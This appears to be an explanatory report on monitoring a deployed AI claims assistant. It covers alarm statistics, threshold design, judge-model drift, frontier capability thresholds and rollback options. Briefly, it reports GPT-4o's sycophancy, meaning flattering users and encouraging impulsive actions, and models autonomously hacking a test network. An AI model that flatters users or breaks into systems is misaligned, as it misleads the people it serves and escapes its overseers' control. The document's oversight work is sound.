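Because errors come in whole numbers, the insurer would raise an alarm at 16 or more in a week. An unchanged assistant reaches 16 in 4.7% of weeks, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 26 weeks is about 71%. Even with the threshold raised to 17, there would be a false alarm in about half of all 26-week periods.

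Testing after every new case can also cause many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined a common check on AI systems that score other systems' answers. The check compares the AI's scores with human scores over a rolling window and repeats a test at the 5% significance level whenever a new score arrives. It raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 26 weekly tests, the level for each is 0.19%, so the insurer would raise an alarm only if it found at least 21 errors in a week. This controls false alarms, but if the true error rate rose to 3.4%, only about one week in five would have that many errors. Because each week is tested separately, three weeks with 17 errors each would not trigger an alarm either, although together they are far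 stronger evidence than one such week.

### Sequential monitoring of average loss

A sequential test combines evidence over time and stays valid however often someone looks at the result. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed one for deployed models. The organisation first chooses a loss for each case, such as 1 for a wrong draft and 0 for a right one. The expected loss, or risk, is then the error rate. After *t* cases, the monitor raises an alarm if

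Lₜ > U₀ + ε

Lₜ is a lower confidence bound on the current risk, U₀ is an upper confidence bound on the baseline risk, and ε is the tolerance. The lower bound has to hold at all times at once, unlike an ordinary confidence bound, which holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. If U₀ has at most a probability δ₀ of being too low, and Lₜ has at most a probability δ₁ of ever being too high, then

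P(ever a false alarm) ≤ δ₀ + δ₁

If the true risk has risen by no more than ε, Lₜ can exceed U₀ + ε only if Lₜ is above the true current risk or U₀ is below the true baseline risk. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most the sum of the chances of those two errors.

The strongest bounds in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations came from a betting method, and a simple version works for the claims office. The insurer starts with an evidence score of 1. After each audited draft it multiplies the score by the probability of that result at a 4% error rate, divided by its probability at 2%:

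Wrong draft: multiply by 0.04 / 0.02 = 2

Right draft: multiply by 0.96 / 0.98 ≈ 0.98

If the true error rate is 2%, the score does not grow on average, since 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96 / 0.98) = 1. A result called Ville's inequality then limits how often it can become large by luck:

P(the score ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ

With δ at 5%, the insurer raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. The 5% covers the 26 weeks and all later weeks combined. If the first week has 17 errors, the score is 2¹⁷ × (0.96 / 0.98)⁴⁸³, or about 6.2, which is too low for an alarm. A second week with 17 errors raises the score to about 38 and triggers the alarm.

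This version is very slow to detect a decline that starts late. An ordinary week with 10 errors multiplies the score by about 0.04. After ten such weeks, the score would be so small that the insurer would need another 20 weeks with 17 errors each to reach the limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can have a similar delay. When the data drift, it tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so a bad month after a good first year can raise the average too little to be detected.

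To avoid this, the insurer can start a new test each week and raise an alarm when any running test crosses its limit. On a logarithmic scale, this is a CUSUM chart, a method from factory quality control that Dolin and colleagues also list. The guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will probably happen eventually, but the average wait for one is at least 1/δ weeks. A limit of 20 therefore guarantees an average wait of only 20 weeks. Guaranteeing at least two years requires a limit of 104, which is reached after three weeks in a row with 17 errors.

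The insurer also has to decide how large an increase to look for. The score above, built around 4%, rises only in weeks with 15 or more errors, so it would be poor at detecting a rise to 2.5%. Smaller increases take longer to detect with any method. For a related test, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay shrinks as the increase in loss grows.

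Uncertainty about the baseline causes further delay. If the 2% baseline was estimated from 2,000 drafts, a bound suited to rare errors puts U₀ at about 2.7%. Even with no tolerance and a score tuned to the right error rate, the insurer would need nine weeks at 17 errors a week to raise an alarm, assuming it splits the 5% equally between the two bounds. With Hoeffding's inequality, U₀ would be 5.0%, and 17 errors a week would never raise an alarm. A larger audit at launch is therefore worthwhile, because it speeds up the detection of every later decline.

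Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested their method on distorted images. They trained a model on clean handwritten digits and set a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Shifting the digits looked like the mildest distortion to people, but it was the only one that consistently harmed the model. With photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently did harm. As intended, the method did not flag visible changes that the models could cope with, but the distortions were artificial and the correct labels were available. The guarantee also requires independent cases and a loss with a known maximum. The insurer can easily monitor its error rate this way, but it would need a cap on the loss per claim to monitor money lost.

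### Late and selective answers

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method allows for late answers, but only if those that have already arrived are representative. Suppose that 400 of the 500 claims in the bad week's audit are simple, and the auditors finish them within days and find 8 wrong drafts. The other 100 need a surveyor's report and take a month, and 9 of their drafts are wrong. Until those reports came in, a chart of finished audits would show an error rate of 2%, although the rate for the whole sample is 3.4%. The insurer should either wait for nearly the whole sample or compare simple claims only with simple claims from launch.

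A system can also change the outcomes that people use to judge it. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts which patients will need readmission within 30 days. Staff give more follow-up care to patients at high risk. If the care works, those patients stay out of hospital, and correct warnings look like false ones.

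One way around this is to monitor only the patients who received standard care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) sets out two conditions under which this is valid. Either the recorded information accounts for everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, or the bias from leaving out treated patients stays constant over time. The method has little power to detect a decline if staff treat the patients whose predictions have become worse. It also assumes that outcomes are available immediately, which is unrealistic for readmissions.

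Appeals against claim decisions are selective too, and they will rise if the insurer explains the right to appeal more clearly, even if the assistant has not changed. The random audit does not have this bias, because auditors decide each sampled claim again whether or not the claimant appeals.

### Stretching an audit with a model's labels

Audits are expensive, but a second model can label all 10,000 drafts cheaply, with some mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of true labels to correct many labels from a model:

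estimated risk = η × A + B − η × C

A is the model's estimate of the average loss on cases without true labels. B is the true average loss on the audited cases, and C is the model's estimate of the average loss on those same cases. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the model. When η is 0, the estimate uses only the audit.

Suppose a second model marks 5.0% of the 9,500 unaudited drafts as wrong. Among the 500 audited drafts, it marks 23 (4.6%) as wrong and the auditors mark 17 (3.4%). With η at 1, the estimated error rate is 5.0% + 3.4% − 4.6%, or 3.8%. If 14 drafts appear in both groups, the standard error is 0.73 percentage points, compared with 0.81 for the audit alone. The best η here is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 3.6% and a standard error of 0.60 points. The insurer would need about 920 audits a week instead of 500 to get the same precision from auditors alone.

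The monitor then applies the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas, with bounds built from the new estimate. The limit on false alarms holds however bad the second model is, as long as the monitor chooses η using only earlier data. The audited and unaudited drafts must also come from the same mix of claims. If auditors check flood claims more often than other claims and nobody adjusts for it, the correction will be wrong.

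The gain in the experiments was modest. Each time step had one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. In an image task with increasing noise, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method with true labels alone did so at about step 800. A method with no new true labels raised no alarm during the test. For a language model that received harder questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. The alarm came earlier with a better labelling model, at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 and 509 with a much smaller model. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so an insurer that wanted 5% would have to wait longer.

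The method can also be slower than an audit alone. The corrected estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so its confidence bounds have to allow for a wider range of values. If the second model's labels agree poorly with the true ones, this wider range slows the test more than the extra labels speed it up.

### When a model judges the answers

The formulas above work for any loss between 0 and 1, including a score for a piece of writing, but open-ended output is hard to score. The assistant's decision to refuse a claim is right or wrong, but the letter explaining the refusal may be only partly correct, or correct but unclear. Companies often use another language model to score such text, and that model's errors then affect the test.

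Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for a judge's typical mistakes with a formula from medical screening:

true accuracy = (share accepted + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose that q₁ is 98%, q₀ is 80%, and the assistant's true error rate is 2%. The judge rejects about 3.6% of drafts, from which the formula correctly gives an error rate of 2%. Then an update makes the judge stricter, and it accepts only 97% of right drafts. It now rejects about 4.5% of all drafts, and the formula, still using the old values of q₀ and q₁, gives an error rate of 3.3%. A one-point drop in q₁ therefore produces almost the same result as the insurer's bad week.

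Lee and colleagues estimate q₀ and q₁ from answers that people have also labelled. In one of their examples, they needed about 200 such answers to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, which is still far too wide to distinguish 2% from 3.4%. They also show that prediction-powered estimates can be biased when the labelled answers come from a different mix than the answers under test. Their own correction avoids this bias only if q₀ and q₁ stay the same for the new mix, and unusual storm claims could easily change both. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by collecting new true labels at every step.

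Li has a good way to tell whether the system has got worse or the judge has changed. People score a fixed set of answers before monitoring starts, and the judge then scores some of them at regular intervals. A change in the monitored system can't affect old answers, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. Li detected a switch between two versions of Google's Gemini in all 60 runs and never mistook it for a change in the monitored system. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify because it also set off the main alarm, but Li attributed it correctly in 110 of 120 runs. If the main alarm and the judge alarm go off close together, the rule attributes the change to the judge, so the insurer could miss a real decline that coincides with an update to the judge.

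Li also found that a test on pooled data never detected a mild decline within a single topic, while separate tests for each topic did. The insurer should therefore test flood claims separately and allow for the extra tests when it sets the limits.

Changing an AI judge's instructions can also hide a decline in performance. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), researchers changed only the examples in a judge's instructions. When most of the examples were acceptances, measured accuracy on a set of questions about videos rose by 26.8 percentage points, although the answers were the same. An equal skew towards rejections did not have the opposite effect. The study covers only judges that accept or reject answers, so judges that score on a scale may behave differently.

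People still need to read some of the output. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service where people reviewed about 300 explanations a week, with more from newly added items. The LLM judge stayed within the range of human disagreement on every measure throughout a large trial, but the reviewers kept finding failure patterns that the agreement scores did not show.

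### Whether an alternative would be better

A higher error rate does not always mean that the insurer should change anything. If a storm produces claims that are hard for everyone, the assistant may err on 3.4% of them and unaided handlers on 5%. The reverse can also happen, when the assistant still errs on 2% of claims but a newer version would err on only 1%. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, criticise risk monitoring, including Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, for missing this distinction. They test the gap between the current decision and the best available one:

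gap = expected cost of the current decision − lowest expected cost of any allowed decision

Their method is meant for planning problems, such as how to divide a city among police patrols. It first works out from the original plan how the planners must have weighed competing aims. It then uses half of the current data to find the best plan under those weights, and the other half to compare that plan with the existing one. The split prevents the new plan from looking good merely because it fits the data that produced it. At the 5% level, the test calls for a new plan if

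√m × (estimated gap − τ) / s > 1.645

Here m is the number of cases in the second half, s is the standard deviation of the cost differences, and τ is the tolerated gap.

The insurer can use a simpler version of this test, because it knows the alternative and can specify how serious each kind of error is. Suppose it runs last month's model on the same 500 claims. The current model alone is wrong on 11 claims, the old one alone is wrong on 3, and both are wrong on 6. The current model makes 8 more errors in 500 claims, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. With no tolerance, the test statistic is about 2.1, which favours the old model. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, it is about 1.5, which is too low to favour the old model. Because the insurer chose this week for its bad result, it should repeat the test on new claims, and the auditors should not know which model wrote which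 draft. The insurer should also treat a wrongly refused claim as a more serious error than a small overpayment.

Zheng and colleagues tested their method on a decision about how to divide shelf space, which stayed fixed while demand changed. Pictures of clothes, shoes and accessories stood in for customer demand. In one test, they replaced some kinds of clothing with others but kept the shares of the three categories the same. At the strongest change, a general drift test raised an alarm in all 50 runs, and their method did so in 6%. In another test, they changed the shares in a way that called for a different division but barely affected running costs. Their method detected the strongest change in 68% of runs, and risk monitoring detected it in 4%. However, they designed this test to be difficult for risk monitoring, so it does not show how often such changes occur in practice.

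Zheng and colleagues also applied their method retrospectively to Atlanta's police zones, which stayed the same from December 2011 to March 2019. A general drift test exceeded its limit at every check. Their test first exceeded its limit in June 2016, before the variation in workload between zones rose by about 18% in 2017. The plan that replaced the zones in 2019 reduced the imbalance by 43%. The timing is encouraging, but one plan in one city is little evidence of how often the method would raise a false alarm. They list explicit control of repeated testing as future work, so a weekly version could have the same problem as the insurer's 26 separate tests.

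The method also depends on a correct model of the costs. If several sets of priorities could explain the original plan, and the plan is still good enough under some but not others, more data will not settle the question. A result below the limit is also inconclusive, because the plan may be adequate or the test may have had too little data to find a better one.

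## Setting thresholds for action

A test can show that 17 wrong drafts in an audit of 500 would be unusual if the assistant were still at its 2% baseline, but it doesn't determine what the insurer should do next. For that, the insurer needs a threshold, a limit set in advance that obliges someone to act when a measurement crosses it, which is called a threshold breach. The insurer should choose the limit before it sees the results, because a manager who is already short of staff can easily find a reason to delay.

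### The parts of a threshold

"No more than 3.5% wrong drafts" is only a limit, and nobody has to do anything when the rate reaches 4%. A complete threshold also specifies the metric, the baseline, the time window, the person who owns the decision, what that person must do, and by when. Three thresholds for the claims office might look like this:

| Part | Error rate | Leaked record | Repeated refusals |
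|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Wrong drafts in the random audit | Letters that contain another customer's medical data | Wrong refusals with the same apparent cause |
| Baseline | 2%, from 2,000 drafts at launch | None | One or two per cause |
| Limit | 3.5% | One | Five |
| Window | One week | Any time | Four weeks |
| Owner | Head of claims | Privacy officer | Head of claims |
| Action | Humans decide more of the claims | Hold all letters with attachments | Humans decide every claim of that type |
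| Deadline | Next working day | One hour | Same day |

The deadline should start when the measurement becomes available. If it started when the owner read the report, an unread email would delay the action. The owner also needs a deputy and the authority to act without calling a meeting.

### Single events and clusters

A rate is a sensible metric for errors that will always occur at some level, but a bad one for leaked medical records, because the insurer would have to wait for more leaks before it had a rate to measure. Public health has a precedent for acting on a single case, since the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even one case of smallpox.

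Gomez and colleagues suggest that an event justifies action before anyone confirms harm if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. They list only three such events: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and loss of the developer's control over a model. The insurer's list should also be short, because a single event on it can interrupt the whole office.

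Clusters need a separate limit because a fault can do serious damage without changing the overall error rate much. The fault that wrongly refused 40 flood claims a week would raise the rate from 2% to 2.4%, and the weekly audit would find about two of the 40. Five complaints about the same invented exclusion are much stronger evidence of a common fault than either of these signals. Gomez and colleagues group incidents by technical, capability or contextual cause and use a different time window for each.

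Companies that develop models also need thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which may come to light only after launch.

### A limit based on costs

The insurer keeps its accounts in euros. Suppose that a wrong decision costs €400 on average, that a human decision costs €10 more than one with the assistant, and that humans err on 1% of claims. Suppose also, for now, that every wrong draft becomes a wrong decision. If the assistant's error rate is *p*, the costs per claim to compare are:

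A: 400 × p

H: 10 + 400 × 0.01 = 14

They are equal when p is 14/400, or 3.5%. More generally:

limit = human error rate + extra cost of human handling ÷ cost of an error

At the 2% baseline, the assistant's errors cost €8 per claim, so using it saves €6 per claim, or €60,000 a week. Humans would make 100 wrong decisions a week instead of 200, but they would cost an extra €100,000, or €1,000 for each error avoided. At a 5% error rate, the assistant's errors cost €20 per claim, and the insurer loses €60,000 a week by keeping it.

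The €400 cost of an error is the least certain of these numbers, and the limit depends heavily on it. If an error costs €1,000, the limit falls to 2%, which the assistant reaches in an ordinary week. If an error costs €200, the limit is 6%. The insurer must also include claimants' losses in this cost. A wrong refusal that nobody appeals saves the insurer money, so a limit based only on its own accounts would be far too high.

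Handlers correct some wrong drafts, which raises the break-even error rate for drafts. In the bad week they corrected 6 of the 17 wrong drafts, so 11 would have become wrong decisions. If they always caught that share, the break-even rate would be 3.5% ÷ (11/17), or about 5.4%. But with only 17 drafts to estimate from, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 17% to 59%, which puts the break-even rate between 4.2% and 8.5%. Until the insurer has a better estimate, 3.5% is the cautious choice.

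### How sampling error changes the limit

The 17 wrong drafts are 3.4% of the audit, just under the 3.5% limit, and one more would have crossed it. Since the 95% interval runs from 2.1% to 5.4%, the insurer might act only when the whole interval is above the limit, which would take 26 wrong drafts.

Requiring so much evidence makes little sense here, because the two mistakes cost the same. Handing all claims to humans for a week when the true rate is 2% wastes €60,000, and so does keeping the assistant for a week when it is 5%. The table compares three rules, assuming that errors are independent.

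| Rule | Chance of acting if the true rate is 2% | Chance of acting if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Act on 18 or more wrong drafts in 500 | 1.3% | 94% |
| Act on 26 or more in 500 | Almost none | 45% |
| On 16 or more, audit 1,000 other drafts from that week, and act if 36 or more are wrong | Almost none | 97% |

If auditing a claim costs €15, each extra audit costs €15,000. An unchanged assistant would trigger an extra audit in 4.7% of weeks, costing an average of about €700 a week. Needless handovers under the first rule would cost an average of about €800 a week, so the extra audit saves little money. But it misses fewer real declines and shows which kinds of claim are going wrong.

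If the true rate is close to 3.5%, any of these rules will often lead to the wrong choice, but the mistake costs little. At 3.4%, for example, keeping the assistant saves only €4,000 a week.

When an error could cause severe and irreversible harm, it is safer to act whenever the limit might have been crossed than to wait for proof that it has. With small samples, however, this rule would lead the insurer to restrict the assistant even in ordinary weeks. An ordinary audit with 10 wrong drafts has an interval from 1.1% to 3.6%, so the insurer would need to audit more claims to avoid this. Rao and colleagues report that an attendee at one of NIST's workshops called recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The insurer should at least record the sample size and interval next to every rate it compares with a limit.

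### Warn, restrict and stop

With a single limit, the insurer has to choose between doing nothing and responding drastically. Graded limits let it take minor steps on weak evidence and reserve drastic ones for strong evidence.

| Level | Trigger | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 16 or more wrong drafts in the weekly 500 | Recheck them and audit 1,000 others | Two working days |
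| Restrict | 36 or more wrong drafts in the extra 1,000 | Humans decide the riskiest claims | Next working day |
| Stop | 43 or more wrong drafts in the weekly 500 | Humans decide all claims | Same day |

The warning costs €15,000, and each week at a 5% error rate costs €60,000. The warning is therefore worth its cost if the check has at least a one-in-four chance of revealing a real decline of that size a week earlier.

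The limit for stopping depends on how many claims people can handle. Suppose the insurer has enough staff to decide 4,000 claims a week without the assistant. If it stopped the assistant, the other 6,000 would have to wait, and each delay might cost €20 in hotel bills, interest and complaints. Having people decide those claims would cost €34 each (10 + 4 + 20), so the limit for them is 8.5% (34/400). If the error rate is between 3.5% and 8.5%, the insurer should hand over the 4,000 claims on which the assistant is most likely to err and let it decide the rest. The 8.5% limit is valid only for a short stop, because the queue grows by 6,000 claims a week and the cost of each delay grows with it.

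### When error rates differ between groups

Of the 10,000 claims submitted each week, 800 come from claimants who file in a second language. If the assistant errs on 5% of those and 2% of the rest, its overall error rate is 0.08 × 5% + 0.92 × 2%, or 2.24%, well below the limit. But on those 800 claims the assistant costs €20 per claim and humans cost €14, so handing only those to humans saves €4,800 a week. Handing over all 10,000 would lose about €50,000.

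This assumes that humans err on 1% of the group's claims. If human handlers also struggle with the language and err on 3%, the group's limit is 5.5% and a handover costs more than it saves. Better translation might help more. The cost of an error can also differ between groups. If claimants in one group have no savings and a wrong decision costs €1,000 on average, that group's limit is 2%.

The error rate for a small group is also harder to estimate. The weekly audit includes only about 40 of the group's claims. After ten weeks the insurer might have found 20 errors in 400 claims. That gives an interval from 3.3% to 7.6%, so the insurer still could not be sure that the rate was above 3.5%. Auditing 400 of the group's claims in one week would give the same precision without the ten-week wait.

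Fairness has to be judged separately from cost. The insurer may decide that no group's error rate should be more than twice that of other claimants, even if correcting the difference costs more than it saves. It should then set a separate limit on the difference, so that nobody has to adjust the €400 to reflect an unstated judgement about fairness.

### What financial regulators do

Gomez and colleagues summarise the materiality thresholds for IT incidents in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). These include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two member states, and a financial impact above €100,000. The percentage helps identify serious failures at small firms, and the fixed number of clients helps identify them at very large ones.

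Under DORA's detailed rules, an incident is generally major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two of the thresholds, although some malicious intrusions count on their own. Requiring two prevents a long but trivial fault from counting as major. A firm must also treat recurring incidents as one if they happen at least twice in six months, share an apparent root cause and together meet the criteria.

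Grouping the insurer's wrongly refused flood claims puts them above the limits for both money and duration, even though few clients were affected. Each refusal cost about $6,000, far below the €100,000 limit, but the 240 refusals together cost $1.44 million over six weeks. The insurer could use this structure for its internal limits whether or not the law requires it to report the fault.

The Bank of England requires financial firms to set impact tolerances, which define the point at which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. A firm must assume the disruption has already happened and work out how long customers can bear it.

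Suppose the insurer decides that nobody should wait more than 24 hours for an emergency payment. Ten emergency claims arrive every hour, and staff working in shifts can decide only six without the assistant. The queue then grows by four claims an hour. After 36 hours it contains 144 claims, and a new claimant will wait 24 hours. The insurer therefore has at most 36 hours to restore the assistant or find more staff, and it should set its threshold for calling in help much earlier.

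### Harm with no single event

Standing conditions, which are continuous harms with no distinct beginning, need a limit on their rate. According to OpenAI's 2025 disclosure, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of a mental health crisis. Gomez and colleagues also cite a 2026 Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions. The term means a risk that the model would distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

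Banks monitor fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose the same for AI, with alerts for a sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase over a defined period, or a rate above the limit for a particular kind of harm.

Anthropic's result shows why a fixed limit on the rate isn't enough: a limit of 1 in 1,000 would have produced no alert, although the rate was rising. A developer should also set a limit for the number of people affected. If ChatGPT's user base grew by half and the rate stayed at 0.07%, another 250,000 people a week would show signs of crisis.

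Measurement is the harder problem because small changes in how software identifies a crisis can noticeably change the measured rate, even though sampling error is tiny with hundreds of millions of users. If an update to the classifier wrongly flagged an extra 0.02% of users, the measured rate would rise from 0.07% to 0.09%, an increase of more than a quarter, even if users were no worse off. The developer therefore has to run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations before comparing the results with its limit.

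Neither figure measures how much harm the models caused. Some ChatGPT users in crisis would have been in crisis without it, and the Anthropic study measured only the potential for harm. The two figures also can't be compared, because one counts users and the other counts interactions. Gomez and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on categories, then measure them continuously, and only then set tolerances. This order makes sense for comparing companies, but a developer can start tracking its own rate without waiting for an industry standard.

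### Capabilities that come to light after launch

A new test or better tools can reveal abilities that a developer did not find before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls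 that would meet the Critical standard.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It also judged its safeguards sufficient for release, but at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It was reasonable for OpenAI to act before confirming the rating, because waiting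 for proof could have done much more harm than an unnecessary pause.

After the launch, more evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports results from the institute's hardest simulated company network, one with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute saw the results as evidence that cyber capability had advanced rapidly since April 2026.

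The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured the models' capabilities rather than what the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons not to infer that a user of the public version could break into a real company. They matter less for OpenAI's Critical rating, which concerns the model's underlying capability, although the head start somewhat weakens the evidence for that too.

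Another outside test, reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, had suggested that the model was less capable. The model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on one set of realistic hacking tasks, but none of the "Elite" ones. The two tests used different tasks, so their results don't conflict, but someone who had seen only Irregular's results could easily have underestimated the model.

A capability threshold should therefore specify who looks for new evidence after launch and how quickly the developer must respond. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. But the framework's main text sets no deadline for restricting a model already in use if later evidence raises its rating. The missing deadline made no difference in December because OpenAI had already rated Astra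 as Critical.

Responding to such a threshold takes substantial computing power and can disrupt ordinary users' work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and that a task running through its programming interface would stop if the monitor for unauthorised actions intervened. A claims assistant built on such a model could halt in the middle of a file. An insurer can't test for Critical capabilities itself, but its contract can require the provider to report any new rating or restriction within a day.

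### Gaming, loosening and accepting steady harm

People judged by a number may find ways to improve it without improving the work. If 16 wrong drafts trigger an extra audit, a tired auditor may dismiss the sixteenth as a matter of wording. If the assistant hasn't changed, four or five weekly audits a year should find 14 or 15 wrong drafts, and two or three should find 16 or more. If ten audits in a year found 14 or 15 and none found more, that would be a reason to have someone else recheck the files. The insurer should also choose the audit sample by computer, and judge auditors on whether their decisions hold up on review, never on the error rate they report.

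Managers can also loosen a limit under pressure. Attendees at NIST's workshops named competitive pressure as a barrier to oversight, and OpenAI's framework explicitly allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The announcement constrains OpenAI because outsiders can object, but OpenAI judges the overall risk itself.

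Critics consider the whole framework too loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says that version is clearer than the previous one but "isn't much of a commitment" because it sets no level of assurance for the safeguards. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025) compares what the framework permits with what it claims, and concludes that reducing AI risks requires stronger governance than industry self-regulation.

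The events of August 2026 partly support the critics. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the rules on 18 August, eleven days after it said it could no longer rule that level out. However, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It restarted the run on 28 August after introducing new security requirements. The threshold led OpenAI to disrupt its training plans, but outsiders had no fixed standard for judging whether this was enough.

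The insurer can protect its own limits more simply. Any change should require approval from someone outside the claims department, come with a written reason, and take effect only in the next quarter. If a breach is already under way, the old limit should apply until the breach ends.

A limit can also make harm below it seem acceptable. At the baseline error rate, the assistant produces 200 wrong drafts a week, or 10,400 a year, and the 3.5% limit allows 350 a week before anyone restricts the assistant. A moving baseline makes this worse. Suppose the insurer resets the baseline every quarter and acts only on a rise of more than 1.5 percentage points. If the error rate grows by 0.3 points a quarter, it will reach 5% after ten quarters without triggering any action. The insurer should keep comparing the error rate with the launch baseline, even if it also tracks recent changes.

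The insurer should also review the baseline at least once a year. If a newer version of the assistant would get 1% of claims wrong at the same price, the insurer is accepting 100 avoidable wrong drafts a week, and none of its alarms will go off.

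## Restricting, rolling back or stopping a system

Whoever responds to a threshold breach needs several options that already work. If the insurer can only turn the whole assistant off, the head of claims will hesitate to do so over a fault in one kind of letter.

### Eight responses, from mildest to strongest

The table estimates how eight responses would work at the claims office if the insurer had prepared for them.

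| Response | Example | Speed | Cost to users | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Handlers see a notice that flood drafts may be wrong | Minutes | Small, but people may ignore it | A contact list and a draft notice |
| Require human approval | A senior handler must approve every refusal | Same day | Slower decisions | Trained staff with time to spare |
| Remove a tool or permission | The assistant can no longer attach documents | Minutes | Handlers do that step by hand | Separate permissions for each tool |
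| Disable a feature | The assistant stops writing letters | Minutes to hours | Everyone loses the feature | A tested switch that covers every route |
| Limit access | Only experienced handlers can use the assistant | Same day | The others work without it | A reliable way to tell users apart |
| Send some requests to another model | An older model drafts the flood decisions | Seconds if built in, otherwise weeks | Weaker answers, some of them needlessly | A classifier, and a second model tested on the same work |
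| Roll back | Last month's version drafts all decisions | Hours to a day | Recent improvements disappear | The old model with its instructions and settings |
| Stop | People decide every claim | Minutes | Long queues | A manual process, and a named person with authority |

The order is approximate. Sending 2% of requests to another model disturbs fewer people than disabling a popular feature, and users may not notice a rollback if the old version was nearly as good.

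Warnings and approvals depend on people noticing errors, and the insurer's handlers catch only about a third of the wrong drafts. Removing a permission works even when nobody notices an error, so it is usually better when the insurer knows which action is dangerous.

If the insurer has rewritten the assistant's instructions since the last version, rolling back only the model leaves a combination that nobody has tested. The textbook chapter *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* stresses version control for both code and models, so that engineers can trace what changed and go back. It also suggests filtering inputs or outputs to keep the system away from cases it handles badly.

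Off switches also need to be tested. The insurer could turn the assistant off for an hour on a quiet morning each quarter and have staff decide claims by hand. That might reveal, for example, that the office software can't assign a claim to a handler until the assistant has written a draft.

### Acting before the cause is known

To restrict a system, an organisation only needs to know roughly which function is doing harm, so it can act while engineers are still looking for the cause.

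In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

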